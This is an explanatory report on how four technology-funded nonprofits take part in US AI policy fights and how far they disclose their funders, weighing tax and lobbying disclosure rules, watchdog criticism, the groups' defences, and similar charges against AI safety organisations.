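# Scrutiny of Tech-Funded Groups in AI Policy: NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, American Edge Project and the Abundance Institute

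## The groups, their part in AI policy, and what they must disclose

American technology companies lobby on artificial intelligence under their own names and also fund nonprofit groups that take positions on it. AI safety advocates, technology watchdogs and journalists complain that these groups help shape AI law while the public has only partial information about who funds them. Much of the criticism concerns groups that disclose some facts about their funding, such as a list of members, but not others, such as the amounts.

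The legal form of the four groups determines much of what outsiders can learn about them. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress are trade associations under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which means they are nonprofits that represent companies and are funded largely by them. The American Edge Project is a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" group, which may lobby freely and do some election work. The Abundance Institute is a 501(c)(3), the usual form for a charity or think tank, and may do only limited lobbying.

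### The four groups

NetChoice is the oldest of the four groups. It started with support from a coalition of online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce, and NetChoice's *About Us* gives its mission as making "the Internet safe for free enterprise and free expression". The page's timeline has no dates, but it puts the launch before NetChoice's part in a Supreme Court case on wine shipments, which the Court decided in 2005. Steve DelBianco is president and chief executive. The group both lobbies and sues states, and it took its challenge to content moderation laws in Florida and Texas to the Supreme Court. Its income grew from $1.5 million in 2018 to $34.1 million in 2022, according to ProPublica's *Netchoice*, a nonprofit newsroom's summary of the group's tax returns. Impala's *NetChoice*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, puts income for 2024 at $22.6 million.

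Adam Kovacevich, who had led Google's policy and external affairs team, launched Chamber of Progress in March 2021. Its first corporate supporters included Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Uber, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition*. The group describes itself as a "center-left" tech industry coalition. It says the companies that fund it, which it calls corporate partners, have no vote on or veto over its positions. At the launch, Kovacevich presented this as a difference from other Washington groups. ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress* shows income of $9.7 million in 2024, down from $29.9 million in 2022.

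The American Edge Project dates from 2019, according to the nonprofit database Cause IQ. In *WHO WE ARE*, it presents itself as a coalition that will describe what American technology does for the economy, small businesses, free expression and national security. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has funded it. Douglas Kelly is chief executive, and the directors include Susana Martinez, a former Republican governor of New Mexico, and Christopher Carney, a former Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania. Grantable's *American Edge*, a profile that draws on tax returns, lists income of $26.1 million for the 2025 fiscal year, the largest of the four groups on the latest figures for each.

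The Abundance Institute, the newest of the four groups, was founded in 2024 and is based in Salt Lake City, according to its LinkedIn profile, *Abundance Institute*. Chris Koopman, its founder and chief executive, told the University of Utah that the institute speaks for "the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet". The university's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* reports a staff of 12 and describes a joint effort on AI and energy policy. The institute is separate from the wider "abundance movement", a loose group of writers and politicians who want government to make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's 2025 book *Abundance* made that movement widely known.

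### Their part in AI policy

The best-known AI fight for two of the groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, was over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. On 27 August, they and six other organisations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Their letter, reproduced in full in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), mainly argued that the bill should have targeted people who misuse models instead of regulating model development, and that the mass-casualty harms it aimed to prevent were "entirely theoretical" while the compliance costs were real. The signatories said they came from across the ideological spectrum, while Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) described them more plainly as "tech and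 business organizations". The letter names all eight organisations but does not identify their funders. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Its successor, SB 53, required much less. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with the heavier duties falling only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Chamber of Progress opposed this bill too. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists it and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opposed outright. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, would drop their objections if the legislature amended the bill. The AI developer Anthropic supported it. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups may not have had time to update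 their positions after amendments the week before, so the analysis may overstate how firmly Chamber of Progress opposed the final text. Newsom signed SB 53 later that month.

The Abundance Institute and NetChoice are both among the 25 names in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*. The list also covers the SANDBOX Act, a 2025 bill from Senator Ted Cruz that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules. Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are also on it. The Abundance Institute and NetChoice appear again in a longer committee document, *List of Supporting Organizations*, which has no date and mentions no bill. It also names the Commerce Secretary, the White House adviser David Sacks and nearly 200 state and local chambers of commerce, a mix that would fit the mid-2025 campaign for a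 moratorium on state AI laws. That connection is a guess, and the list is weak evidence of support for any particular measure.

The largest question in 2026 is whether federal law should preempt, or override, state laws on AI. NetChoice thinks it should. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The FTC issued a draft in July 2026. NetChoice's comments (2026) praised the draft's aim but doubted its method, arguing that the statute behind it has no preemption clause, that courts will not defer to the agency's view of its own powers, and that a company that relied on the guidance would have no viable defence against a state's lawyers. NetChoice therefore asked the FTC to recommend that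 Congress pass an express preemption provision. Until Congress acts, NetChoice wants companies that follow state law in good faith to be protected from FTC action.

In the same comments, NetChoice quoted at length from a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado's AI law. NetChoice identified xAI as a member but did not disclose how much xAI pays it. In a note under the signature, it added that the views were its own and might not be those of every member.

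The positions of the other three groups are less certain. The Abundance Institute supported the Cruz framework, which aimed in part to prevent a patchwork of AI regulation, and this suggests a position similar to NetChoice's. Chamber of Progress fought two state bills, which could equally reflect support for a single federal rule or a dislike of those particular bills. The American Edge Project makes a general case for American technology, which doesn't show whether it wants a single federal rule.

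### What the law makes public

Nearly all tax-exempt groups above a modest size file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year, and anyone may read it. The form shows total income, spending, assets and senior staff pay, such as the $524,064 Chamber of Progress paid Kovacevich in 2024. It also splits income by type, but these categories don't identify who paid. NetChoice reports almost all of its income as contributions, while Chamber of Progress reports almost all of its income as payment for services. Both get most of their money from companies, so the difference probably reflects how their accountants treat dues.

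Groups report gifts, generally those of $5,000 or more, on an attachment called Schedule B. A 501(c)(3) must give the IRS the donors' names, but the tax code keeps them out of the public copy. Under a 2020 Treasury rule, 501(c)(4) and 501(c)(6) groups no longer have to give the IRS the names, though they must keep them on file. The public copy can still show the size of individual gifts, so a reader may learn that a single donor gave, say, $20 million but be unable to tell from the form who it was.

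By contrast, a group that gives more than $5,000 to another American organisation must list the recipient, the amount and the purpose of the grant. Charities and social welfare groups must also report their grant totals again for each programme, according to the wording on the 2024 return of the American Journalism Project (2026), a charity that funds local news.

The American Edge Project's 2025 return lists 14 grants totaling $160,000 and names the recipients, but the group does not have to identify the sources of the $26.1 million it took in. Excluding investment income, it received exactly $26 million that year and exactly $24 million the year before, according to figures reproduced by Grantable. Such round sums suggest a few large payments rather than many small ones. The figures also reach the public late. The group's fiscal year ends in October, and the IRS received the 2025 return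 in September 2026, so a gift from November 2024 took 22 months to appear even as part of a total.

One reason to treat spending and donations differently is that a tax-exempt group owes the public some account of what it does with untaxed money, whereas publishing donors' names can expose them to reprisals. The Supreme Court protected the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, because of that risk in 1958. In 2021, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, it struck down California's demand that charities give the state their major donors' names.

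An outsider can usually trace a gift if the giver is a nonprofit, because the gift appears on the giver's public tax return. *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*, by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, traced $580,000 from NetChoice to an organisation called Patriot Voices this way. A technology company files no public tax return, so a gift from its own funds leaves no such record unless the company or the recipient chooses to publish it.

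The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act comes closer to making groups name companies. A group whose staff lobby Congress or federal agencies above certain thresholds must register and report every quarter roughly what it spent and which issues and bills it worked on. It must also name any other organisation that both gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and actively takes part in planning, supervising or controlling it. This rule doesn't cover a company that only pays its dues. The group can also leave an active company out of the filing if the group's public website lists the company as a member or contributor and the filing gives the web address, unless the company plans, supervises or controls the lobbying in whole or in major part. The National Association of Manufacturers challenged the naming rule as a burden on free association, and a federal appeals court upheld it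 in 2009.

The easy option for a trade association is thus to list its members online, and the Act does not require it to disclose how much each one pays. The Act also does not cover much of the activity in the fights over AI law. It does not apply to a letter to a state governor, and its definition of a lobbying contact excludes testimony before a congressional committee and written comments in a public docket like the one NetChoice answered.

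A separate disclosure rule applies to testimony, such as the testimony on AI competition that Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, gave to a House subcommittee on 2 April 2025. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) said that the industry was thriving and that overregulation was the biggest threat to its competition. He described the institute as a "mission-driven nonprofit" and said the views were his own.

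House rules require witnesses from outside government to submit a CV with their written statement. They must also declare any federal grants and contracts, and any money from foreign governments, that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months and that relate to the subject of the hearing. Witnesses are also asked whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in that subject. None of these requirements covers donations from American companies. For example, Chilson would have had to declare a $50,000 federal grant to the institute for work on AI competition, but not a $5 million donation to it from an AI developer. There is no evidence that the institute received either payment.

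### What each group publishes

The two trade associations are more open about names than the other two groups. NetChoice's website has a members section, and its members include Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and X, according to Issue One. Chamber of Progress' website links to a page of partners. Neither group's tax return breaks its income down by named company.

| Group | Funders' names | Amounts | Conditions, or funders' say over positions |
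|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice, 501(c)(6) | Members, on its website | Total income: $22.6 million in 2024, per Impala | No terms in its return; says its comments may not reflect every member's view |
| Chamber of Progress, 501(c)(6) | Corporate partners, on its website | Total income: $9.7 million in 2024, per ProPublica | Says partners have no vote or veto |
| American Edge Project, 501(c)(4) | Its return need not name them | Total income: $26.1 million in fiscal 2025, per Grantable | No terms in its return |
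| Abundance Institute, 501(c)(3) | Not established | Total income: $7.1 million in 2024 | Not established |

The last column contains little information because Form 990 does not require groups to report what a donor wanted in return. It has only each group's own statements about its independence, which outsiders cannot check against a contract.

The Abundance Institute's funders remain unknown. Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, a directory of tax filings, has a single return for it, with income of $7,096,663 in 2024 and no donors named. The institute's fundraising page, *Abundance Institute*, asks the public for tax-deductible gifts, and the University of Utah's profile mentions no backer. These sources do not show that the institute hides its funders or that technology companies are among them, so the label "tech-funded" has less support for it than for the other three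 groups.

The record does show Koopman's and Chilson's earlier careers. Koopman helped to launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. Chilson came to the institute from the same centre and had previously worked at Stand Together, according to his biography, *About Neil*. Ballotpedia's *Stand Together Foundation* traces Stand Together, a philanthropic network, to donor seminars that the industrialist Charles Koch founded in 2003. Chilson's former job there does not show that the network funds the institute, though critics of Koch may find the connection telling. The institute's funders are most likely to be found in the returns of grantmaking foundations, which would have to list any grants to it.

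## The critics' case that partial disclosure hides industry influence

At its strongest, the critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology companies pay outside groups to argue for policies the companies want.
2. The groups' names and descriptions of themselves do not reveal who pays.
3. Lawmakers, journalists and readers give more weight to a view that seems to come from an independent source.
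4. A group that discloses its funding only in part therefore gets more weight for its views than it would if the audience knew the rest.

The critics' argument holds even if a group believes everything it publishes and its claims are true, because a reader who thinks the group is disinterested will trust it more than one who knows about the money. A list of members on a website doesn't satisfy the critics because a state senator who reads a letter or an op-ed may never see the list.

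AI safety advocates and general technology watchdogs both make this case. The critics on the AI safety side are Transformer, a news site on AI policy, and Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The watchdogs include the Tech Transparency Project, Issue One and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The watchdogs supply much of the evidence, a good part of which they gathered in disputes over antitrust, privacy and children's safety. Their evidence is strongest on the American Edge Project and NetChoice, and it does not cover the Abundance Institute.

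### Company money and apparent independence

Critics can easily show that companies pay for advocacy, partly because some companies publish lists of the groups they fund. In August 2021 the Tech Transparency Project combined the lists from Google, Facebook and Amazon into a searchable database. The project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* counted 771 organisations that at least one of the three had funded since 2015, and 58 that had received money from all three. Some of these organisations had publicly defended the companies. The Progressive Policy Institute, for example, testified at legislative hearings and argued against breaking the companies up.

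Being listed in the database is weak evidence about any one group, though. The 771 include downtown associations, music groups and addiction charities, and the 58 include the American Antitrust Institute, which argues for stronger antitrust enforcement. The database also relied on the companies' own disclosures, so it missed any gift they kept private.

A newer attempt, The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's Lobbying Web* (2026), puts federal lobbying by seven companies and their allied groups at $1.3 billion from 2020 to early 2026. The figure covers all subjects, not just AI. It appears to include all of a group's lobbying if one of the seven is a member, even when many other firms pay dues, which would overstate the companies' share. But it leaves out state lobbying, think tanks and lawsuits.

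There is less evidence that apparent independence earns a group extra weight. Michelle Kuppersmith, then executive director of Campaign for Accountability, the Tech Transparency Project's parent organisation, acknowledged in *New Searchable Database Shows Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (2021) that support from funded groups "only carries weight if the public assigns value".

Legislators do meet these groups more often than they meet the companies behind them. Maggie O'Neil, a Democratic state representative in Maine whose data privacy bill failed, said she had very rarely heard directly from Facebook, Google or Amazon, according to Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses*. Organisations lobbied on their behalf instead. But O'Neil plainly knew which companies the organisations were lobbying for, so her experience is better evidence that companies work through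 others than that lawmakers are fooled.

The number of groups may matter more than how well any one group hides its industry backing. SOMO's *The United States*, the Dutch research organisation's account of technology lobbying, quotes a witness to the last days of California's 2025 legislative session. She estimated that a hundred people were working the floor, half of them to kill a single bill on automated decisions. Company lobbyists worked alongside trade associations with overlapping memberships. The same overlap appears in Washington. The Senate Commerce Committee's longer list of supporters has separate entries for Google, Meta, NetChoice and TechNet, another trade association. Both companies belong to both associations, so a reader who counts the names will count each company three times.

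### The American Edge Project

The American Edge Project fits the critics' argument better than the other groups do. Its name doesn't suggest a link to Facebook, which helped launch it, and its legal form lets it keep its donors private.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust*, which follows the group's activity up to December 2021, starts from the group's first tax return, which showed a single $4 million donation for the period to October 2020. Facebook had told the Washington Post in May 2020 that it was contributing to the group, and the watchdog concluded that Facebook was the only funder. That inference is strong for the first period, when there was one donation and one known donor, but it doesn't establish who funded the group in later years.

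According to the same investigation, American Edge had 24 coalition members, including NetChoice, and in 2020 it gave eight of them between $7,500 and $25,000 each. Several later published articles that matched American Edge's message. The Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council received $15,000, and its president, Karen Kerrigan, wrote an op-ed in a California newspaper warning that a Senate antitrust bill would hurt small businesses. The largest grant went to the Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank, which published a 21-page paper on technology and national security and acknowledged the funding on the last page.

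The Tech Transparency Project does not establish whether the op-eds carried a similar note. This gap matters because the charge is that readers did not know. Some recipients would probably have agreed with American Edge anyway, and the watchdog itself thought it natural for one of them, the Center for Individual Freedom, to promote an anti-regulation message.

By 2024 American Edge was campaigning against AI regulation. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* used Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements, to show that the group spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads between February and June, reaching 6 to 7.5 million people. The ads mostly argued that AI regulation would harm small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. One called regulation "pro-China legislation". Many urged readers to write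 to their representatives against "anti-innovation legislation", without naming any bills.

Transformer also used tax records and CNBC reporting to trace $38 million to Meta, essentially all of the group's income in its first two fiscal years. The next tax return showed another $47.5 million, whose source Transformer could not identify. Meta is an obvious candidate, given its earlier gifts and its opposition to major AI regulation at the time, but neither fact proves that it paid.

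Doug Kelly, American Edge's chief executive, told Transformer that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader, and that his group was running "a comprehensive campaign to inform people about the threat to our future". He argued that losing its technological edge could endanger America's security and economy, and said intelligence officials had been warning of this for some time. His statement defended the ads' message but did not address who had paid for them. Meta did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

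The Facebook ads account for about half of one percent of the $34 million the group spent in the year to October 2024. Transformer noted other activity, including a Newsweek op-ed by two board members and a deal to sponsor a new technology section at Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet. The Ad Library covers only Meta's platforms, so it cannot show where the rest of the money went.

Grantable's figures bring the finances up to the latest return:

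| Fiscal year, to October | Income | Spending | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.0 million | $2.7 million | Meta, per Transformer |
| 2021 | $34.0 million | $21.6 million | Meta, per Transformer |
| 2022 | $47.5 million | $46.8 million | Not identified |
| 2023 | $31.9 million | $30.4 million | Not identified |
| 2024 | $24.1 million | $34.0 million | Not identified |
| 2025 | $26.1 million | $28.2 million | Not identified |

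Contributions to the group since November 2021 total about $129 million, more than three times the sum Transformer traced to Meta. Its assets fell from $16 million in 2023 to $4.1 million in 2025, so at its present rate of spending it needs large new gifts every year. It still makes small grants, and 12 of the 14 organisations it funded in 2025 had also received money the year before.

There is little evidence of what American Edge did in 2026. In March, *"AI Promoter" American Edge's Dark Advisors* (2026), a post on the personal blog PEU Report, mentioned that the group was airing a commercial praising AI. The group will probably not file its IRS return for the year to October 2026 until September 2027, if it keeps to its usual timing.

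### What Issue One found in tax returns

Issue One investigated grants that concern children's online safety, not AI. They bear on AI policy only indirectly, through NetChoice, which made the largest of them and is active in both fields. Issue One compared the grants with each recipient's total income.

Patriot Voices, a social welfare group founded in 2012 by former Republican senator Rick Santorum and his wife Karen, raised roughly $740,000 in 2024. About 78 percent of that, $580,000, came from NetChoice, which made no larger contribution to any other nonprofit that year. Patriot Voices has campaigned against the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would give children and parents more control over social media features and passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024. Michael Beckel, Issue One's research director, said the public deserves to know whether such "innocuously named organizations are independent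 actors or carrying water for special interests".

The Stop Child Predators Coalition depended even more heavily on NetChoice in 2023, when the trade association supplied all of the $210,000 the coalition raised. Meta provided 99.9 percent of the roughly $125,000 that a related charity, the Stop Child Predators Partnership, received over two years. Issue One says the two groups support tougher penalties and closer monitoring for sexual offenders, and does not link them to any position on technology regulation. A focus on offenders might suit companies that don't want lawmakers to focus on platforms, but that is speculation. The returns show that the groups relied on technology money, but not what the companies got for it.

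The Patriot Voices case is stronger, since the group worked against a bill that would regulate NetChoice's members. But the returns can't show whether it would have opposed the bill without the grant, or which NetChoice members supplied the money. The method also fails when no nonprofit return records the gift. Issue One could not tell who gave the Stop Child Predators Coalition the $95,000 it raised in 2024. The method could uncover a NetChoice grant to a group that campaigns on AI, but Issue One has not reported one.

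Issue One and a coalition of mental health, youth and online-safety organisations launched a pledge that asks nonprofits across the country to disclose any funding from, or partnerships with, large technology companies. Patriot Voices received its $580,000 from NetChoice rather than from Meta or Google, so on a narrow reading it could sign the pledge without disclosing that money.

### The narrower charge against NetChoice and Chamber of Progress

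NetChoice and Chamber of Progress publish the names of companies that fund them, and journalists use those names. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) quoted a Chamber of Progress official against state AI laws and, in the same sentence, listed Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Apple and Amazon among the group's members. In *'Progressive' Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases*, Dayen (2025) reported that Chamber of Progress had asked the Trump administration to intervene in lawsuits over the use of books and articles to train AI models, and that most of the biggest technology platforms supported the group.

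Critics of the two groups also attack their political branding. Katie Paul, the Tech Transparency Project's director, told Pluribus News that the groups may brand themselves for Republicans or Democrats but are "rowing in the same direction", against any regulation of technology. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, partly agreed. He said his group, like others in the industry, spends a lot of time "fighting adverse bills", and that it looks for arguments that will appeal to progressives, such as that a delivery tax falls hardest on the poor. This is ordinary persuasion, and he was open about it, but a reader might still take the word "progressive" as a sign of independence from business.

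The remaining complaint about disclosure concerns amounts and onward grants. A trade association that gets equal dues from thirty companies is in a different position from one that gets half its income from a single company, but readers can't tell them apart from the published lists. Onward grants make the original funders harder to trace. NetChoice's membership is public, but someone who comes across Patriot Voices has no reason to look up NetChoice's members.

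Critics also object to op-eds, letters and testimony that leave out the funders. The clearest AI example is the 2024 letter against California's SB 1047, which NetChoice and Chamber of Progress signed without naming their funders. Governor Newsom's staff could have found both groups' members online in a few minutes, so the omission probably hid little from them. Leaving out funders could matter more to a newspaper reader who sees only a group's name under an op-ed. But the op-eds that the Tech Transparency Project documented came from American Edge's grantees, and critics have no comparable case against NetChoice or Chamber of Progress.

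### Build American AI and paid influencers

In 2026 journalists and watchdogs reported a different practice, in which individuals posted paid messages about AI without naming the sponsor. The reports centred on Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) separate from the four groups. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it at its launch as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours federal over state regulation of AI. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* lists Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the super PAC's backers. Unlike the super PAC, Build American AI does not have to report its donors. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and was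 starting a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of the influencer campaign because a marketing agency invited her to join it. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) quotes at length from her WIRED article, which reported offers such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. An agency employee told her that the client wanted creators to mention China and the importance of beating it. In a sample script, the speaker had "just learned" that China was trying to overtake America in AI and worried that it might obtain her children's personal data. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar approaches.

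Two influencers who post about family life published videos in favour of American AI, which they labelled as advertisements without identifying the advertiser. Their viewers had no name to look up, whereas viewers of American Edge's Facebook ads could at least learn which group had placed them and then look into its funding. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the industry, and its headline is less precise than the facts it relies on. The headline lists OpenAI as a funder, while Transformer names Brockman, the company's president.

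Writing for the Midas Project, Tyler Johnston argues in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that such payments mislead people. He writes that a television ad against a bill has to identify its sponsor and a super PAC has to report its spending, but a paid social media post can look exactly like a sincere opinion. His article was about a burst of similar posts against a Florida data center bill in February 2026. He suspected a marketing firm of organising them, but acknowledged that he had no "smoking gun" and that the funding was unclear.

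The Midas Project published a larger investigation in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" received money to promote articles about AI, mostly without disclosing it. Its author, Philip Dowdell, found shortened links in their posts that routed readers through a tracking address before the article. He tied the address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups, and counted at least two dozen campaigns on AI.

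The tracking links are good evidence that one company organised the posts, but they do not identify its clients. One post carried an advertising label and mentioned Build American AI. Many of the other campaigns attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and it would be odd for a group with ties to OpenAI's president to pay for that. Urban Legend, which declined to comment, works for a wide range of clients, some with conflicting aims.

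## The groups' defence, and the same charge against AI safety groups

Unlike the sponsors of the influencer campaigns, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress name their corporate funders, and both have answered the charge that those companies control what the groups say.

### No vote, no veto

Chamber of Progress gives its corporate partners no vote or veto, and says it speaks for no single company and keeps to its principles "even when our partners disagree". Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, describes the group as his own political project. He told Pluribus News that he started it because he was "a pro-tech Democrat" who wanted to join a debate among Democrats, which would mean the companies pay for arguments he would make anyway.

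NetChoice also says its members do not vote on its positions. Its mission of free enterprise and free expression would lead it to oppose many technology laws even without their encouragement.

If these statements are accurate, Meta cannot order NetChoice to oppose a bill, but a company without a vote can still withdraw its funding. Chamber of Progress's income fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. The reason is not clear from its tax returns, and its partners may have had no complaint, but a group that can lose so much income in two years has good reason to keep its partners happy. Companies can also choose which groups to fund. Pluribus News counted at least a dozen technology trade groups working in state capitals, so a company can pick those whose leaders already agree with it. Kovacevich may sincerely hold his views and still have his budget because companies chose to fund someone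 who holds them.

Lynette Spillman, a sociologist who has written a book on trade associations, told Pluribus News that there is no "knock-down evidence" that these groups generally increase their members' profits directly. She said membership is cheap, so big companies join many associations "as a sort of insurance policy". Such a company may care little about any one position an association takes. Her account fits NetChoice, which has many members, much better than the American Edge Project, which got essentially all of its early income from Meta.

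Meta similarly says that it does "not always agree with every policy or position" of the groups it supports, and that nobody should read its membership or support as an endorsement. Its 2025 list of about 200 organisations makes this somewhat credible, since it includes both the liberal American Constitution Society and the conservative Federalist Society. But the list, which also includes the American Edge Project and the March of Dimes, a charity for mothers and babies, doesn't give amounts, so a reader can't tell a sponsored dinner from a gift of millions. It is easy to believe that Meta occasionally disagrees with a group that gets a small part of its budget from the company, but harder to believe that Meta would have supplied nearly all of a group's income for two years while disagreeing with its main message.

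NetChoice is also on Meta's list. Chamber of Progress is not, but Meta calls the list "representative", so the omission proves little. The Abundance Institute's entry is more useful because the institute's tax return names no donors. Meta says it worked with the listed organisations and sometimes supported their events, so the entry is evidence of a link between the institute and Meta, but not of a donation.

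### The merits of an argument and the privacy of donors

A more general defence is that an argument should be judged on its merits, whoever pays for it. For example, NetChoice told the FTC that the federal ban on deceptive practices has no preemption clause. A lawyer can check that claim by reading the statute, and NetChoice's accounts would not help. Rejecting it because xAI is a NetChoice member would be an error of reasoning.

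The defence is weaker when the audience cannot check a group's claims. The SB 1047 letter's claims about costs and harms are partly forecasts, so a governor's aide with a week to read the bill has to rely to some extent on the judgement of the people making them. Funding may also affect which arguments a group makes, since a group can publish only true statements and still leave out facts that would embarrass its members.

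Donors also have a claim to privacy, which rests mainly on two Supreme Court decisions. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the NAACP showed that members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence after their membership was revealed, and the Court unanimously protected its membership list. *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) protected donors more broadly. California had demanded that charities confidentially disclose their donors to help it police fraud. The Court ruled, by six votes to three, that a state must tailor such a demand narrowly to its purpose. It found that California had not done so, because the state collected names from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them.

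Both decisions limit what a government may demand, but a group can still choose to name its donors, as Issue One asks in its pledge. The Court has also been readier to accept compulsory disclosure in elections, as it did in *Citizens United* (2010), which also freed companies to spend on them. The reprisals Meta might face for a donation bear little resemblance to those a civil rights activist faced in 1950s Alabama. The privacy argument is strongest for individuals who give to an unpopular cause, and it applies equally to donors to AI safety groups.

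### American Resolve and Transformer's own donors

Industry's defenders also make accusations against their critics. The clearest case is an exchange between Transformer and Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI. Leamer was already a prominent voice on technology policy as head of the Digital First Project, which presented itself as a nonprofit working for "market-friendly policies". Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reported that Digital First was not a separate legal entity. Leamer said it was a project within American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) set up in 2022 by Stephen DeMaura. At the time, DeMaura and Leamer were both vice presidents at Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm.

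American Resolve's tax returns show where most of the money went:

| Year | Income | Spending | Paid to Targeted Victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $505,000 | $266,405 | $200,405 (75 percent) |
| 2023 | $547,000 | $399,473 | $344,038 (86 percent) |
| 2024 | Not reported by Transformer | $157,500 | No breakdown in the return |

The donors are unknown. In 2022 American Resolve reported no payroll spending but gave $20,000 to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group whose board included Leamer. A partner at Targeted Victory now runs American Resolve. American Resolve's secretary, a former managing director of Targeted Victory, is president of Build American AI.

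Transformer also suggested that Meta may have had an interest in the work. The Washington Post had reported in 2022 that Meta hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok, and Digital First ran advertisements against TikTok early the next year. The timing suggests a link, but no record shows Meta's money reaching American Resolve, and many politicians with no tie to Meta were also attacking TikTok. The payments are firmer evidence, because they show that a nonprofit with its own name and public spokesman spent most of its money on the firm whose executives had created it. They do not prove that the firm overcharged or that Leamer was insincere.

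In his reply, Leamer did not dispute the figures. He said that Transformer, its editor and its staff had taken money from, or worked for, organisations engaged in "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". He named Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Transformer printed Leamer's statement with a link to a full list of its own and Tarbell's donors. It also asked him who funded Digital First, American Resolve and Build American AI, and he did not provide a list.

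Leamer had a fair point about who does the scrutinising. Transformer supplied much of the evidence on the American Edge Project, and its readers should know that it has received money from a funder that wants rules on advanced AI. Readers can check Transformer's figures against public tax returns. Transformer also discloses its funding, while Leamer's organisations offer no comparable list of funders.

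The conservative Washington Examiner made a related charge in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, an article about Tarbell, which pays the salaries of journalists it places in newsrooms. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied in the article that it "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors". This is much the same assurance as "no vote or veto", and it has the same gap, because a donor who cannot edit an article can still decline to renew a grant. The paper widened the charge in September 2026, when Crozier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI.

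### State campaigns and congressional fellows

Two nonprofits that want AI safety laws, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, have campaigned together in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). All three states considered bills that would make AI companies publish safety plans. In Nebraska, the groups hired the same law firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying by mid-March. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, days before he introduced a bill that both groups supported.

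Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of the group's money came from eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, but a past job is weak evidence of who funds a group now, and the same applies to the Abundance Institute's staff.

Encode told the Examiner that it was nonpartisan and worked with policymakers of both parties. The Secure AI Project said the public in the states where it worked overwhelmingly supported "responsible guardrails on AI". Neither statement addresses who funds the groups. Their ties to the political left, which the Examiner emphasised, have little to do with disclosure, and hiring lobbyists before a bill appears is normal. The more serious finding is that the two groups, based in Washington and San Francisco, run an organisation called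 Tennesseans for AI Safety. The name hides its out-of-state sponsorship, the same practice that critics of industry groups complain about.

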